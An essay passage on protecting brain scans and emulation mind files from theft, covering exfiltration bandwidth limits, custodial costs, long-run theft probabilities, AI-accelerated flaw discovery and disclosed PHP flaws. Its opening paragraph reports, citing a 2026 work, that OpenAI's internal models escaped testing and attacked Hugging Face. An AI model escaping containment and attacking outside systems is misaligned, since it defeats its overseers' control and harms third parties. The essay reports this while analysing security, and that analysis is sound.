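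Guarding an asset is also more complicated when it can report trouble. AI models do not always cooperate with the people guarding them. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models got out of internal testing in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company can reasonably respond by tightening containment and inspecting everything its models send.

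An emulation might try to get out because somebody was mistreating it. A host that inspected the emulation's messages for stolen data could also delete its complaints, and would learn whatever it told its lawyer or doctor. The emulation would be safer if it had a small private channel to an outside trustee, and the host could slow the channel down but not read or close it. Even a limit of one kilobyte a day would let the emulation send a call for help, and stealing 6 petabytes at that rate would take billions of years.

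### The case that minds are easier to guard

Minds could be easier to guard than weights because they need not serve millions of users. RAND assumes that a commercial model must be online nearly all the time and is therefore hard to isolate. If a million people were each receiving ten words a second, the company would send out about 60 megabytes per second. A limit on outgoing traffic that allowed this would also let an attacker copy out a one-terabyte model in under five hours.

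AI companies can narrow the gap by compressing their answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text usually compresses better than weights, so a company could lower its traffic limit without cutting off its customers. It also proposes having the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text. An emulation at human speed could run under a strict limit without either measure. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) suggests placing systems that exchange a lot of data with the weights inside the same protected area. A host could similarly put the emulation's simulated body and surroundings there, so that only conversations and finished work would have to leave.

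Fewer people would also need access to a mind file than to model weights. AI companies use their weights for training, research and several kinds of service, whereas no researcher needs to experiment on a mind file once technicians have finished building it. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the company limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

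The argument is strongest for a mind that nobody is running. A custodian could encrypt the file, unplug the drives and lock them in a vault, and the trustees could keep their shares of the key elsewhere. Unplugging the drives would meet one of RAND's most demanding requirements, complete network isolation, at little cost. Somebody would still have to test the drives and replace failing ones, but that is far simpler than protecting a service that answers questions day and night.

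The advantage shrinks once emulations run in large numbers or at high speed. A data centre with 10,000 emulations, each allowed 10 megabits per second, would need 100 gigabits per second. An intruder who could use all of it to steal one mind would need less than six days, so the hardware would have to enforce a separate limit for each emulation. A single emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would need 10 gigabits per second for video calls with equally fast friends outside, enough for a thief to copy its mind file in eight weeks. Text would use far less, but it seems harsh to ban someone from video calls permanently.

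A more basic objection is that RAND's framework assumes that whoever holds the file is honest. An AI company owns its weights and loses money if somebody steals them, so it generally has reason to protect them. But a dishonest host of a brain scan or emulation could follow every rule for keeping outsiders away and still steal it.

### Which defences carry over

Much of RAND's advice would apply to mind files with little change. A custodian should keep as few copies as possible, know where each one is, check its suppliers and pay outsiders to try to break in. Requiring approval from two people would also help, provided they did not both work for the host. RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server and raising an alarm if anybody opens it, though many of its experts doubted that such traps work. Convincing decoys of mind files would be unusually easy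 to make, because an encrypted mind file looks like random noise and a custodian could simply fill some drives with random numbers.

Other measures require a rich company. At level 3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of the staff if that is more. At level 4, the team should also be able to find unknown software flaws itself. If each of 24 specialists cost $200,000 a year, the team would cost $4.8 million a year. A custodian with 10,000 stored minds could cover that by charging $480 a year for each, but a clinic with 100 would have to charge $48,000, which few families could pay for long.

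Cost would therefore push families towards a few very large custodians, which could afford better security but would also be more attractive targets. Regulation could set minimum security standards for smaller custodians. A RAND study of how to make AI developers follow security standards looked at the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and concluded that rules need competent institutions, inspections and enforcement. All three would cost money, and the dead clients of a failing clinic couldn't pay for inspections or move their files elsewhere.

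## Could defences hold for as long as a mind lasts?

An AI company needs to protect a model's weights for a few years, until newer models overtake it. A mind file might need protection for a century or more, which is long enough for a small yearly risk of theft to add up to a large one.

### A small risk every year

Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing a usable copy of a mind. Over a century, the chance of theft is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). At 0.1% a year, it is about 10%. Keeping it below 10% for a thousand years would require a yearly risk of no more than about 1 in 9,500.

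These rates are only illustrations, because nobody has guarded a mind file. The risk is also held constant, whereas if defences kept improving, the total risk could level off. For example, if the risk started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the total over the first century would be about 18%, and later centuries would add almost nothing. More than half of that risk would fall in the first ten years.

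The early years matter so much because a better defence can't undo an earlier theft. A host that fixes a flaw changes only its own machines. The thief can still run the stolen copy or, if it is encrypted, keep it until somebody finds a way to decrypt it.

One response is to keep a mind file offline and not run it until defences improve, but the person's family would have to do without them in the meantime.

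An emulation's speed also affects its lifetime risk of theft. At 1,000 times human speed, it would live a subjective century in about five weeks, during which a 1% yearly risk amounts to 0.1%. At a hundredth of human speed, that century would take 10,000 years, and theft would be practically certain. The fast emulation's advantage would shrink if the attackers were fast emulations too, since they could try far more attacks in a day. The emulation's file would also remain worth stealing after the five weeks.

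### What extra copies do to the risk

Extra copies make a mind harder to lose but easier to steal, and the two effects are far from equal in size.

The table assumes that each host has a 0.1% chance each year of letting thieves take a usable copy, and a separate 0.1% chance of having its copy destroyed by an accident or attack. It also assumes that the hosts fail independently and that the owner replaces any destroyed copy at the end of the year.

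| Hosts with a copy | Chance of at least one theft in a century | Chance of losing every copy in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 26% | 1 in 10 million |
| 5 | 39% | 1 in 10 trillion |

The second copy is worth having for most people because it almost eliminates the risk of total loss, though it roughly doubles the risk of theft. The fourth and fifth copies reduce a risk that is already tiny and add about 13 percentage points to the chance of theft. Even if the owner never replaced lost copies, the chance of losing all five would be only about 1 in 130,000.

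In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that deleting an emulation when other copies exist "seems at worst like property damage", because somebody can restore it from a backup. This may understate the loss if the deleted copy had years of its own memories. Restoring a backup would still repair some of the damage from a deletion, but it would not take a stolen copy away from the thief.

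If trustees held the keys elsewhere, encrypted backups would add much less risk of theft than the table suggests. Most of the risk would come from the host that runs the emulation.

The very small chances of total loss depend on the hosts failing independently. Suppose they all use the same software, and a flaw in it gives attackers a 0.1% chance each year of wiping every copy at once. The chance of total loss over a century is then about 10%, whether there are five copies or fifty.

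Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015) discusses the trade-off in everyone using the same well-funded security system. Attackers may find it very hard to break, but one success compromises everybody. Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considered it an open question whether a variety of systems would be safer.

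For a mind, the answer could differ between theft and loss. If five hosts each have a 0.1% yearly risk and fail independently, the chance of theft over a century is 39%. If they always fail together, thieves get no more opportunities than they would with one host, so the chance of theft falls to 10%, but the chance of losing every copy rises to 10%. With equally secure hosts, identical systems would therefore be better for confidentiality and different ones for survival. An encrypted backup on disconnected drives avoids much of this conflict because an attack over the network can't reach it. Eckersley recommended disconnected backups for critical systems generally.

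### Is attack or defence gaining?

Whether the yearly risk falls depends partly on how AI changes computer security. To break in through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix and get it installed on every affected machine. AI has sped up some of these jobs more than others.

AI has made finding software flaws much easier. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to help them secure their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated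 as serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A thief could use a flaw like that to impersonate a host that an emulation's trustees had approved.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, notes that the project came with up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The curl result is mildly encouraging for emulation hosts because it suggests that careful checking can leave few flaws for the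 next tool to find.

The evidence of a jump is stronger for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend. It is therefore doubtful that the yearly risk of theft will stay constant, at least for the next few years.

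Restricting the best models to defenders can delay attackers, but probably not for long. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer think it possible to keep these models' abilities from malicious users. But the first month after the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was calmer than many people had feared, according to *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

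Fixing flaws has become the slowest step. By 22 May, developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A fix took two weeks on average, and some of the volunteers who maintain the software asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quotes a count from the same day that also includes less serious flaws, with 97 fixed out of 1,596 reported.

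These figures were early, and Anthropic expected many more fixes within its usual 90-day deadline. But five months into the project, only 202 of the findings, or 0.8%, had been fixed, according to the security company VulnCheck. Fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer, because people first have to check each one. The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number of fixes, and his *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticises the company for withholding the details that outsiders would need to judge its claims.

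An emulation host might do better than these volunteers. Businesses using another of Anthropic's tools fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code. A host could do the same with its emulator, but it would still have to wait for other people to fix the operating system and encryption libraries that the emulator depends on.

### What happened to PHP

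In October 2026, defenders had to respond to two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites. Attackers could exploit the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, without logging in. The vulnerable code dated back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, according to Laracraft's *PHP2Shell*.

PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, and Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes mass patching around the world. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaw to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

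By 26 October, nobody had reported widespread exploitation of PHP2Shell. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one laboratory's decoy servers and network sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. A researcher elsewhere recorded 35 successful break-ins, but on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. Attacks had not spread more widely partly because it was hard to write an exploit that worked on many different servers. The security company Trail of Bits said it had written a reliable one, which it kept private.

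A month later, researchers disclosed another flaw that reopened the same attack path, as Arghire reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026). A host that had installed every fix in October would have needed to update again.

Defenders were less fortunate in two other cases that year. In July, attack tools appeared online within hours of researchers disclosing a flaw in the website software WordPress. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* says the company was already seeing signs of the attack on its customers' systems. MacDonald's *Field Notes* reports that in the spring, attackers quietly probed a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, for 17 days before cPanel's maker disclosed it.

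In seventeen days, an intruder could copy a 6-petabyte mind file three times over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If the hardware limited the link to 10 megabits per second, they would get about 1.8 terabytes, or 0.03% of the file, though they could still take the encryption key.

Installing a fix also does not show whether someone broke in earlier, as Laracraft points out. An emulation host would need to keep detailed logs where an intruder could not edit them, then search them each time a serious vulnerability is disclosed.

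For now, AI seems to be finding flaws faster than people can fix them, which favours attackers. Anthropic expects this to reverse eventually, as developers use AI to remove flaws before releasing their software. That is plausible, although Anthropic sells tools for doing this. If it is right, people scanned before the reversal would face more danger than people scanned after it, and later improvements in security would not recover any copies of their scans that had already been stolen.

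### Could software be free of flaws?

Formal verification could let defenders stop relying on fixes for some of their software. Programmers write an exact description of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code always does it, with a computer checking each step. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing can try only some of them.

The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, a small kernel, which is the part of an operating system that keeps programs separate and controls their access to memory. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of its code matched their description of what it should do. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. Verifying everything that runs an emulation would be a far larger job, but a host could start with the parts that handle keys and isolate minds from each other. AI could reduce the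 work by writing more of the proofs.

A proof can't protect against dangers that its assumptions leave out. If the description doesn't forbid copying a snapshot, a program that copies one could still be proved to match it. The seL4 proof also assumes that the hardware works as documented, so it would not stop somebody from attaching a device to the server's memory. An employee with permission to export a mind file could still steal it.

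Eckersley argued in the August 2015 conversation that making computers truly secure would require rebuilding the hardware from the ground up. Many computers contain smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s, which at the time nobody had thoroughly re-engineered to withstand modern attacks. Chips can also leak secrets through their timing, power use or radio signals. Verified software on such a machine would be safer than ordinary software, but a well-equipped attacker could target the hardware instead.

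### If computing power is easy to steal

The balance between attack and defence would also matter to people who had never been scanned. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to their computers' processing time. They think it would be more likely to destabilise world politics if processing time were easy to steal.

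Stolen computing power would be unusually valuable in a world with emulations because thieves could turn it into labour almost immediately. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley said that an emulation with a thousand times more resources could copy itself enough to do roughly a thousand times more work. The copies would share a goal, so they would need less management than a thousand strangers. A government that hijacked a rival's data centres could therefore gain a workforce while the rival lost one. Eckersley also warned that groups of emulations with reason to fear each other might attack first, and the conflict could escalate.

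Criminals already steal computing power, commonly by using other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency (Schneier, 2018, *Hijacking Computers for Cryptocurrency Mining*). Mining suits large numbers of hijacked home computers because each can make guesses on its own.

An early emulation would be much harder to run this way. Holding a petabyte of synapse strengths would take 62,500 home computers with 16 gigabytes of memory each, and they would have to exchange signals constantly. If they did so once per simulated millisecond and each exchange took 50 milliseconds over the internet, the emulation would run at no more than a fiftieth of human speed. Thieves who wanted a fast worker would have to take over a large data centre, where the owner would probably notice thousands of busy machines. This protection would disappear if hardware improved enough for one ordinary computer to run a person.

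Eckersley and Sandberg think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This is a better argument about world politics than about the security of any one mind. Slow processors would limit how many stolen copies a thief could run at first, but the thief could keep the file until faster ones were available. If emulation arrived sooner, people would also be storing minds before defences had improved.

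Eckersley and Sandberg's "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" tentatively suggests that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start. That would presumably make it harder for any single group to dominate. But the scans could be stored for decades, giving thieves all that time to copy them.

One of the paper's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", and a commenter in a science-fiction forum thread, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, calls it "intriguing and disturbing". The commenter adds that if highly capable AI came before emulation, it would probably find hacking an emulation relatively easy. That objection looks stronger in 2026, when AI is already good at exploiting flaws and nobody has emulated even a mouse. But people could also use the same AI in the years before the first human emulation to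 secure the computers that would run it.

### Should emulation research be open?

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open science and open-source software for emulation if people can secure the computers that run it. They say openness may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Their proposal concerns methods and code, so a project could follow it while keeping every mind file private.

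Open code would let outsiders look for flaws and let trustees check that a host was running the published version of the emulator. It could also spread power more widely. In 2015, Eckersley warned that private development of AI by large companies could concentrate power in a few hands.

Publishing an emulator would give thieves one of the main things they need to run a stolen mind. Keeping the emulator secret would help only until somebody leaked it, but even a delay of a few years would protect people while defences were weakest.

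These flaws stayed in PHP's public code for 14 years, so publishing code does not guarantee that anybody will find its flaws in time. AI makes searching for flaws much cheaper for both defenders and attackers. Openness is therefore likely to improve security only if somebody pays people to fix the flaws, and the open-source projects in Anthropic's programme had too few people to do this.

A developer could get some of the benefit with less danger by publishing its software in stages. The software for encryption, access control and isolating minds could be open from the start, so that researchers could attack it while it protected only fly and mouse data. The program that runs a human mind could stay closed until the security software had survived several years of attacks. A long wait would leave a few companies in control for longer, but the program could not be made secret again if it were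 published too early.
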